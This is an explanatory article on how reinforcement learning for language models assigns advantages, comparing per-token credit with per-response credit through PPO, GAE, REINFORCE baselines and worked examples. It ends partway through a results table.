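# Sequence-Level Advantages in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

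## What does an advantage measure in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and shifting towards the actions that brought more reward. The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the average expected reward from the same situation. The concept is older than language models and comes from control problems and games, where a learner makes many separate decisions. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, and many of their methods compute a single advantage for a model's whole response to a prompt, including its reasoning. These methods then apply this *sequence-level advantage* to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the response.

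### Values and advantages

The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, such as the position on a game board, and the *action* $a_t$ is what the learner does there. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. After every action the learner receives a *reward* $r_t$, which may be zero for most of a game, and the environment moves to a new state. One complete attempt at the task is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards,

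$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so the return differs from one attempt to the next and the useful quantities are averages. The *value* of a state is the average return when the policy plays on from it. The *action value* fixes the first action and lets the policy play on after that. The *advantage* is the difference between the two, as in the definitions of Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

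$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Take a board game that pays 1 for a win and 0 for any other result, with no discounting, so that a value is simply a chance of winning. In one position the player has three legal moves:

| Move | Probability under the policy | Action value $Q$ | Advantage $Q - V$ |
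|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 0.5 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Exchange | 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Retreat | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

The value of the position is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.60. An exchange wins half the time, but its advantage is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 because the policy does better on average. The advantages, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero in every state because $V$ is the average of $Q$ under those probabilities.

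An advantage therefore depends on the policy. Suppose training raises the probability of advancing to 0.9, leaves 0.05 for each of the other two moves, and doesn't change later play. The value of the position rises to about 0.76 and the advantage of advancing shrinks to about 0.04, although the move is as strong as before.

### Origin of the term

The term goes back to Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, a technical report from the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory. Baird wanted to control systems that run in continuous time or in very short steps. Q-learning, an established method, stores an estimate of the action value for each state and action and picks the action with the highest one. With short steps this works badly. One poor action that lasts a thousandth of a second hardly changes the total return, so the action values within a state come out nearly equal, and small errors in the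 estimates can reverse their order. Baird's remedy was to store the difference between actions directly, and to divide it by the length of the time step, $\Delta t$, so that it does not vanish:

$$A^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{\Delta t}\left[Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')\right].$$

The asterisks mean that play is optimal after the first action. Baird compares each action with the best action, whereas the modern definition compares it with the policy's average. So under his definition the best action has an advantage of zero, and any worse action has a negative advantage. If the action values in the table assumed optimal play afterwards and the time step were 1, the three moves would have advantages of 0, −0.30 and −0.55.

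On a simple control problem with noise or short time steps, Baird's algorithm learned more than 100,000 times faster than Q-learning. With long steps and no noise, it was only slightly faster. In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, Harmon, Baird and Klopf tested the algorithm on a simulation of a missile chasing a plane. The algorithm converged regardless of step length, while Q-learning failed as the steps became short.

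Another reason to work with advantages, according to Dayan and Singh (1995), is that they should be easier than values for a neural network to represent. In a task with a penalty for each move, the advantages might typically be −1, 0 or 1, while the values run up to the greatest distance from the goal. But Dayan and Singh also noted that a program can learn a state's value from its known relation to the values of neighbouring states, and advantages appear to have no such equation of their own. Baird's method therefore had to learn the values as well.

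*Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) gives the modern definition, which replaces the maximum with the current policy's value, and cites Baird for the idea. The paper uses it in policy gradient methods, a different family of algorithms from Baird's and the one from which most reinforcement learning for language models descends.

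### The policy gradient and the baseline

A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly (in a neural network, its weights), in the direction that raises the average return $J(\theta)$. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, derives the direction in a few steps. The average return is a sum over all possible trajectories $\tau$, each contributing its total reward $R(\tau)$ times its probability $p_\theta(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, the gradient of that sum is the average of $R(\tau) \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$, which a program can estimate by sampling trajectories. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the policy's choices and terms for the environment's responses. Only the policy's choices depend on $\theta$, so

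$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

Each gradient term points in the direction that makes the sampled action more probable, and the total reward sets how far the update moves in that direction.

An early form of this rule is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams also gave a version for episodes of several steps in which a single reward $r$ arrives at the end. In present notation it changes the parameters by

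$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the reward. Every step of the episode receives the same credit, $r - b$. Many current methods for language models have this form.

Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, provided that the baseline does not depend on the action. For a single state $s$,

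$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all the actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. If $b$ varied with the action, it could not be factored out of the sum and the proof would fail. But $b$ may depend on anything that happened earlier, and Schulman and colleagues prove the result for baselines that use all the states so far and all the previous actions.

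Subtracting a baseline can change the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its average. Suppose a policy picks one of two actions with equal probability, the rewards are 11 for the first and 10 for the second, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an update of either +5.5 or −5.0. The average is +0.25, which correctly favours the first action, but estimating it reliably would take many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, both actions give exactly +0.25. A bad baseline can be worse than none. For example, a baseline of −100 would give +55.5 or −55.0, which has the same average but about ten times the spread of the updates without a baseline.

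Williams's analysis gave no basis for choosing between baselines, though he mentioned a running average of past rewards as a common option. Sutton and colleagues recommended using the best available estimate of $V^\pi(s)$, which makes the weight on each action an estimate of its advantage. Schulman and colleagues wrote that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. In 1999 a learned value function seemed almost indispensable. Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE, which doesn't use one, learned much more slowly than methods that do and had "received relatively little attention".

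### Estimating an advantage

In practice nobody knows the true advantage. Many methods train a second model, the *critic*, to predict values, and build their estimates from its predictions. The simplest is the *temporal-difference error*, which compares the critic's prediction before an action with the reward and the new prediction after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the critic is exact, the average of $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is $Q(s_t, a_t)$, so $\delta_t$ equals the advantage on average. Computing $\delta_t$ requires only one further step, which keeps its variance low. But if the critic is inaccurate, $\delta_t$ is biased, meaning it is wrong on average.

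The alternative is to play to the end and subtract $V(s_t)$ from the actual return. Here $V(s_t)$ is only a baseline, so an inaccurate critic causes no bias. But the estimate has higher variance, because the return includes the luck of every later step.

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed in the 2015 paper, covers both cases and everything between them. It adds up the temporal-difference errors from step $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink according to a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

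$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\delta_j.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the first error remains. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the actual return minus $V(s_t)$.

Suppose three moves remain in the board game, the critic's predictions before them are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, and the player wins. With $\gamma = 1$, the temporal-difference errors are +0.1, −0.3 and +0.6. The estimated advantage of the first move is 0.1 at $\lambda = 0$, about 0.32 at $\lambda = 0.9$, and 0.4 at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals the win (1) minus the initial prediction (0.6). Raising $\lambda$ makes the estimate depend less on the critic's prediction after the move, which rose only slightly, and more on the actual win.

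Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than variance, because extra samples average out variance but do not remove bias. In their experiments, the best values of $\lambda$ were near 1 but usually below it. The best range was 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a simulated two-legged walker, and $\lambda = 0$ performed poorly. When the simulated body had to learn to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. All of these tasks give a reward at every time step, which gives a critic much more to learn from than it has with text.

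### Proximal policy optimization

The policy gradient formula assumes *on-policy* data, sampled from the current policy. After one update the policy has changed, and strictly the learner should discard the batch and sample a new one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a method, PPO for short, that takes several updates from the same batch. It corrects for the mismatch with the *importance ratio*, the probability of the sampled action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

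$$\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Maximizing the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ without any restraint can produce destructively large changes, so PPO maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \bar\rho_t\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

where $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio. The clip leaves a ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ unchanged and replaces any ratio outside that range with the nearest endpoint. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

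Consider an action with an advantage of +2 whose ratio has reached 1.5. The unclipped term is 3.0 and the clipped term is 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 and stays there if the ratio rises further, so this sample contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −2 at the same ratio, the policy has moved the wrong way. The two terms are then −3.0 and −2.4, and the minimum is the unclipped −3.0, so the gradient still lowers the action's probability. The clip therefore removes a sample's gradient only after the policy has moved far enough in the direction indicated by the sign of the advantage.

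At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so PPO takes an ordinary policy gradient step. Lambert says policy gradient training commonly takes one to four steps per batch.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, it was −0.39, which was negative because of one task, a running "half cheetah". As the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, the clip limits what the objective rewards but does not bound the ratio itself. All the actions depend on the same parameters, so updates from other samples can push a ratio well outside the clipping range.

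### A language model as a policy

A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt and the text generated so far, and whose action is the next token. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program samples one, appends it to the text and repeats until the response ends. Many implementations instead treat the whole response as one action.

The reward comes from outside the model. A *reward model* is a second network, trained on human preferences, that gives a finished response a single score. The preferences are usually people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model, and later applied InstructGPT's methods to ChatGPT. A *verifier* is a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. The research institute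 Ai2 used about 10,000 prompts with verifiable answers in the last stage of training its Tülu 3 models.

Lambert describes how reinforcement learning for language models differs from the classical problem. The policy starts as a capable pretrained model rather than with random behaviour, so trainers often subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, although many recipes for reasoning models now omit it. In the standard setup, the whole response receives a single reward. Trainers usually set $\gamma = 1$, so the reward counts as much for an early token as for the last one. Transitions are deterministic because each new state is the old text with the chosen token added. If the values are exact, the temporal-difference error therefore equals the advantage, with no need to average over next states.

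When a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a prompt or partial response is the chance that the policy will finish with a correct answer. If the policy solves a problem three times in ten, the prompt has a value of 0.3. With that value as the baseline, a correct response has a sequence-level advantage of 0.7 and an incorrect one has −0.3. A *token-level advantage* is the change in value when the model adds one token. If a line of algebra raises the value from 0.3 to 0.5, the token-level advantages along that line add up to 0.2. The training program receives only the 0 or 1 for the complete response, not intermediate values such as the 0.5. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out from that reward which tokens were responsible for it.

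## Is the action one token or the whole response?

Computing an advantage requires first defining an action, and researchers who train language models use two definitions. The action can be the next token, so that a 1,000-token response contains 1,000 actions, or it can be the whole response. Both definitions give the same gradient when the policy trains on its own fresh responses, but the number that multiplies each token's gradient has a different meaning under each.

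### The two formulations

The token-level formulation is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model for multi-step problems, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps each part of it onto text generation. An episode is one response, which ends at an end-of-sequence token or at a maximum length.

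The other formulation is a *contextual bandit*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In a bandit problem, a gambler picks a machine and collects whatever it pays, and the choice has no effect on later rounds. In the contextual version, the learner sees some information before choosing. For a language model, that information is the prompt, and each possible response is one machine, or "arm".

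| | Token as action | Response as action |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and text so far | Prompt |
| Action | Next token | Whole response |
| Decisions per response | One per token | One |
| Reward | 0 until the last token, then the score | The score |
| Advantage | Change in value from one token | Score minus the prompt's value |

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for the bandit view, which treats the whole response as one action. People and reward models score only complete responses, and each new state is just the current text plus the chosen token, so they saw no need to model the intermediate states. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) adopts the bandit view for similar reasons and simplifies it further. Sampled responses to a problem tend to cluster into a few recurring lines of reasoning, so the paper treats each cluster as an arm and tracks the probability that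 the model picks an incorrect one.

Common practice mixes the two definitions of an action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *From r to Q* that developers train reward models on comparisons between whole responses, as in a bandit, and then run PPO with a value and an update for every token. They called this "an interesting contradiction".

### A three-token example

Suppose the prompt is a word problem whose answer is 12, and the model responds in three tokens:

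- The first token is "So" or "Well", with equal probability, and has no effect on what follows.
- The second is "multiply", with probability 1/3, or "add", with probability 2/3.
- After "multiply", the third token is "12" with probability 3/4 and a wrong number otherwise. After "add", it is always a wrong number.

A verifier gives a reward of 1 for "12" and 0 for anything else. The value after "So multiply" is therefore 0.75, and the value after "So" is 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25. The chances are the same after "Well", so the prompt's value is also 0.25.

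Suppose the model writes "So multiply 12" and earns a reward of 1. The table shows three numbers that could multiply each token's gradient. The last row is *uniform credit*, which gives every token the response's sequence-level advantage.

| | "So" | "multiply" | "12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Value after the token | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Token-level advantage (change in value) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
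| Reward minus current value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Uniform credit (reward minus prompt's value) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The "value after" the last token is simply the reward, because nothing remains to be decided.

### Why the two formulations have the same gradient

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

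$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In the example the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/8, and the logarithms −0.69, −1.10 and −0.29 add up to −2.08, the logarithm of 1/8. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If $R$ is the reward and $b$ a baseline, then

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

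The left side is REINFORCE for a single action, the whole response. The right side is REINFORCE for $T$ actions that all receive the same credit, which is the form Williams gave for an episode with one reward at the end. The two sides are equal for every sampled response, not just on average, so a program that implements one also implements the other.

The two formulations also have the same objective. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) writes the expected reward of a response as the expected sum of its token rewards, which are all zero except the last. The choice of formulation therefore makes no difference on-policy, as the blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* explains. It does matter when the responses come from an older policy. In that case, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin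 and colleagues, 2025) describes the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one.

### Token-level advantages add up to the sequence-level advantage

Let $s_t$ be the state before token $t$, so that $s_1$ is the prompt. With a reward only at the end and no discounting, the advantage of every token except the last is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and the advantage of the last is $R - V(s_T)$. When these are added, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

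$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = \big[V(s_2) - V(s_1)\big] + \big[V(s_3) - V(s_2)\big] + \dots + \big[R - V(s_T)\big] = R - V(x).$$

This is a *telescoping sum*. In the example, 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is the reward of 1 minus the prompt's value of 0.25. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls this total a "credit budget" and treats token-level credit assignment as the problem of dividing it.

They also describe GRPO, a widely used method that compares several responses to the same prompt, as spreading this budget uniformly over the tokens. Strictly, uniform credit gives each token the whole budget, so the three tokens receive 2.25 in total, three times the budget.

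A related sum appears in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its original derivation treats the response as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues derived it again with tokens as actions. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ they obtained

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

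where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it, and $V^*$ is the optimal value with that penalty included. The right side has the form of a token-level advantage. Over a whole response it adds up to $R - V^*(x)$, and $V^*(x)$ cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. So a method derived for whole responses still implies a number for each token.

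### Three lists with the same average gradient

The three lists of weights in the example look very different, yet each gives the correct gradient on average. This follows from a general result by Schulman and colleagues, which applies to any weight that can be written as a term minus a baseline. The term may depend on anything in the trajectory, but its average for a given state and action must equal the action value $Q(s_t, a_t)$. The baseline must be fixed before the action.

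Token-level advantages meet this condition by definition, since they equal $Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$. Reward minus current value replaces $Q$ with the actual reward, which averages to $Q$ over the possible continuations. In the example, "multiply" has an action value of 0.75 and the reward was 1. The extra 0.25 comes from luck in sampling the later token, and such differences average to zero. Uniform credit also uses the actual reward, but subtracts the prompt's value instead of the current value. Both values are fixed before the model samples the token, so either can serve as a baseline.

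The last position gives a numerical example of the cancellation. A model turns a raw score for each possible token into a probability. After "So multiply", "12" has a probability of 0.75. Slightly raising the raw score of "12" increases its log-probability at a rate of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and decreases the log-probability of the wrong number at a rate of 0.75.

| Third token | Probability | Gradient for the score of "12" | Token-level advantage | Uniform credit |
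|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

With token-level advantages, the average update is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.1875. With uniform credit, it is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.25, which is also 0.1875. The averages match because uniform credit gives both possible tokens 0.5 too much, and adding the same amount to every alternative, like subtracting a baseline, doesn't change the average update.

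At the first position, the cancellation happens across responses. "So" receives an advantage of 0.75 in this response, although it contributed nothing. But only a quarter of the responses that begin with "So" are correct, and in the other three quarters the word receives −0.25. Its average advantage is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.

### Why uniform credit does not estimate each token's advantage

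It is tempting to conclude that uniform credit is a noisy measurement of each token's advantage, and that averaging over enough responses would reveal the advantage itself. This is true of reward minus current value but not of uniform credit. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, work out what uniform credit averages to for a given token when the baseline is the prompt's value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - V(x) \mid s_t, a_t\right] = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(x) = A(s_t, a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - V(x)\big].$$

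The error in a token's uniform credit is the amount by which the value had already changed before that token. For "12" it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. This error stays the same however many times the model writes "So multiply 12", because uniform credit always gives the last token 0.75, while its advantage is 0.25.

The error can reverse the sign of a token's credit. Suppose another token after "So multiply" reduced the chance of a correct answer from 0.75 to 0.6. Its advantage would be −0.15, but its average uniform credit would be 0.6 − 0.25 = +0.35. Training would still make the token less likely on average, because the average credit of the alternatives at that position would be higher. A token's credit is therefore informative only when compared with that of the other tokens the model could have written there.

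Early in a response, by contrast, credit is right on average but can be wrong in a single response. When the model writes "So multiply" and then a wrong number, "multiply" receives a credit of −0.25, although it raised the chance of success by 0.5. Uniform credit therefore makes training noisier.

The sequence-level advantage itself contains no such error. If the action is the whole response, its action value is the reward, 1, and the value of the only state is 0.25, so the advantage of "So multiply 12" is exactly 0.75. Uniform credit assigns this number, which is correct for the response, to each token.

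### A test of baselines for partial responses

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the two kinds of baseline. One method used REINFORCE with a single weight for the whole response and a running average of past rewards as the baseline. The other, which they called vanilla policy gradient, trained a critic and subtracted its prediction at every token, like the "reward minus current value" row in the example. They trained models with 6.9 and 7 billion parameters to summarize posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 then judged the models' responses against reference responses.

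| Task and model | Win rate, one weight per response | Win rate, critic at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Dialogue, Pythia | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Dialogue, Llama | 55.3% | 52.3% |

Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in this kind of training. But the two methods follow essentially the same gradient on average, so the results are better evidence about baselines than about the right definition of an action. On these tasks, a critic for partial responses did no better than a running-average baseline, and it required an extra model. The responses were also short, averaging about 39 to 47 tokens in the Llama dialogue runs. A critic could help more when a response contains thousands of tokens of reasoning and its expected reward changes along the way.

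### Rewards before the last token

The simple form of the telescoping sum assumes that the reward arrives only at the end. Trainers break this assumption when they penalize each token for drifting from the starting model. A token's advantage is then its own reward plus the change in value, $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$.

Suppose "multiply" carries a penalty of 0.3. The model writes it a third of the time, so the value of the prompt falls from 0.25 to 0.15, as does the value after "So". The value after "So multiply" remains 0.75, because it counts only later rewards. In "So multiply 12", the advantages are 0 for "So", −0.3 + 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.3 for "multiply", and 0.25 for "12". They add up to 0.55, which is the total reward of 0.7 minus the prompt's value of 0.15. The sum still telescopes as long as $R$ includes the penalties, but a token's advantage is no longer just the change in value, which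 is 0.6 for "multiply".

Giving every token the same credit of 0.55 is also still correct on average. The total credited to "12" includes a penalty that "multiply" incurred, but that penalty came before "12", so it acts as part of the baseline. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. If every token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and the response's score equals the sum of those rewards, then the score alone is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

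He and colleagues conclude that methods such as PPO and GRPO can already model token-level rewards. The theorem establishes less than that. The average gradient is correct, but a single response still doesn't show how much of the reward came from each token. The condition is also demanding, because a reward model trained on human comparisons isn't guaranteed to add up hidden token rewards in this way.

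*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) proves that a learner that sees only whole-response scores may have to try all $A^H$ possible responses, where $A$ is the number of possible tokens at each of $H$ positions. If the learner observes a reward for every token, the exponent falls to a number that is usually much smaller than $H$ for a language model, because the model already tends towards good responses. This reduction comes from the extra information in the rewards, so dividing the same final score among tokens would not achieve it.

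### Discounting

With a discount factor below 1, the plain sum of the advantages no longer telescopes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, and without the penalty, the values before the three tokens are 0.2025, 0.225 and 0.75. The advantages are 0, 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, and 0.25. They sum to 0.70, but the reward minus the prompt's value is 0.7975. The intermediate values cancel only if each advantage is discounted back to the start. The sum is then 0.6075, which equals the discounted reward of 0.81 minus 0.2025.

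Hu and colleagues show that uniform credit also biases the gradient in this case if it uses the full reward while the aim is to maximize discounted reward. In the example, choosing "multiply" over "add" is worth 0.75 in full reward but only 0.675 after discounting, so uniform credit pushes too hard towards "multiply". Schulman and colleagues note that discounting biases the gradient when the aim is to maximize the full reward, even if the critic is exact. The usual choice of $\gamma = 1$ avoids both biases.

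### Imperfect critics

The token-level advantages in the example also rely on exact values. Suppose a critic has learned nothing about partial responses and predicts 0.25 for all of them. The changes in predicted value for "So multiply 12" are 0, 0 and 0.75. They still add up to 0.75, because the intermediate predictions cancel even if they are inaccurate. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the critic has divided the credit correctly among the tokens.

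If the program used these changes as advantages, "multiply" and "add" would both receive zero in every response, and training would never shift probability from one to the other. Hu and colleagues show that, for a one-step estimate, this bias is at most $1 + \gamma$ times the critic's largest error.

Reward minus current value avoids this bias because it uses the critic only as a baseline. With the same uninformed critic, it gives each of the three tokens an advantage of 0.75, so credit is uniform.

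## How does PPO estimate an advantage for every token?

PPO estimates each token's advantage using a critic, which predicts future reward from the text so far. This was the standard method when developers first trained language models on human feedback. Many later dropped the critic because it took a lot of compute and was often inaccurate. It is unclear whether these problems came from treating each token as an action or from poorly trained critics.

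### Four models

PPO with human feedback uses four networks, whose roles *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out:

| Model | Role | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities that the policy started from | No |
| Reward model | Scores complete responses | No |
| Critic | Predicts the future reward from each partial response | Yes |

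The critic is typically a copy of a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. It predicts how well a particular policy will finish a partial response, so the correct prediction changes as the policy improves. A reward model, by contrast, scores a finished response regardless of which model wrote it.

*AMIR-GRPO* (2026) notes that the critic is roughly as large as the policy and sharply increases the memory and computation required. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the program holds 28 billion in memory and trains 14 billion. Without the critic, it would hold 21 billion and train 7 billion. Removing the critic saves more than a quarter of the memory, because a network in training also needs space for its gradients and optimizer state. When a verifier replaces the reward model and trainers omit the penalty for drifting from the reference model, only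 the policy and the critic remain.

### A reward for every token

The reward model produces one score for the response, but PPO needs a reward at each step. The program therefore gives every token a penalty for drifting from the reference model and adds the score at the last token, $T$:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} \text{score}(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

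Suppose the policy gives "multiply" a probability of 1/3, the reference model gives it 1/6, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. If the policy gave the token a lower probability than the reference model did, the penalty would become a small bonus. The program computes these rewards once, when it samples the response, and holds them fixed during the updates.

### Working backwards through the response

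The formula for GAE adds up all later temporal-difference errors, but a program doesn't need to repeat the sum for each token. With $\gamma = 1$, it starts at the last token and works backwards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here is the calculation for "So multiply 12", with a score of 1, a penalty on "multiply" only, and an imperfect critic:

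| | "So" | "multiply" | "12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −0.07 | 1 |
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Temporal-difference error | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage of "multiply" is 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.71, and the advantage of "So" is −0.10 + 0.95 × 0.71 = 0.57. PPO then uses these advantages in its clipped objective to update the policy.

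The same calculation also gives the critic's training targets. Each target is the critic's old prediction plus the estimated advantage, and training reduces the squared error between the critic's predictions and these targets. At $\lambda = 1$ the targets are 0.93, 0.93 and 1, the total reward still to come at each token. At a lower $\lambda$ they depend partly on the critic's old predictions.

### Why the critic is hard to train

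With a verifier and no penalties, the critic's target is 1 at every position in a correct response, including a mistake that the model later fixed, and 0 at every position in an incorrect response, including the correct steps before the error. The critic can learn which steps mattered only from many responses. Long partial responses almost never occur twice, so the critic must generalize from similar ones.

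Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, measured how well this works for a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. They stopped responses at nine points and sampled 128 continuations from each, which gave a good estimate of the true value. (VinePPO uses such continuations in training, in place of a critic.) The critic correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell between neighbouring points 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than chance. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution reduced the chance of success by 0.99, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.04.

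Values of $\lambda$ below 1 also cause a problem in long responses. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. For most of a long response, the advantages therefore depend mainly on the critic's predictions and very little on the actual reward.

### The case for dropping the critic

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO guards against highly variable updates, which are a small risk for language models. Updates vary widely when a policy starts with random behaviour, as in the settings PPO was developed for, but a pretrained model already strongly favours certain tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model they used for dialogue, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 tokens together had more than 90%. They concluded that reducing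 variance further wasn't worth the bias that a critic introduces.

To test this, they trained the Llama model with $\lambda$ set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell each time they lowered $\lambda$. Clipping acted on fewer than 5% of the loss terms on average, and removing it improved the reward slightly if at all. They took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy stayed close to the version that had generated the responses.

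REINFORCE with one weight per response beat PPO in all three of their comparisons. Their summary claims a lead of 3.2 to 20.3 points in win rate for "vanilla policy gradient REINFORCE". Their table of results gives 3.1 to 23.3 points for REINFORCE with a single weight, and 2.8 to 20.3 for the vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the critic but uses it only as a baseline. The table below divides REINFORCE's lead into two steps:

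| Task and model | PPO's win rate | Gain from using the critic only as a baseline | Further gain from one weight per response |
|---|---|---|---|
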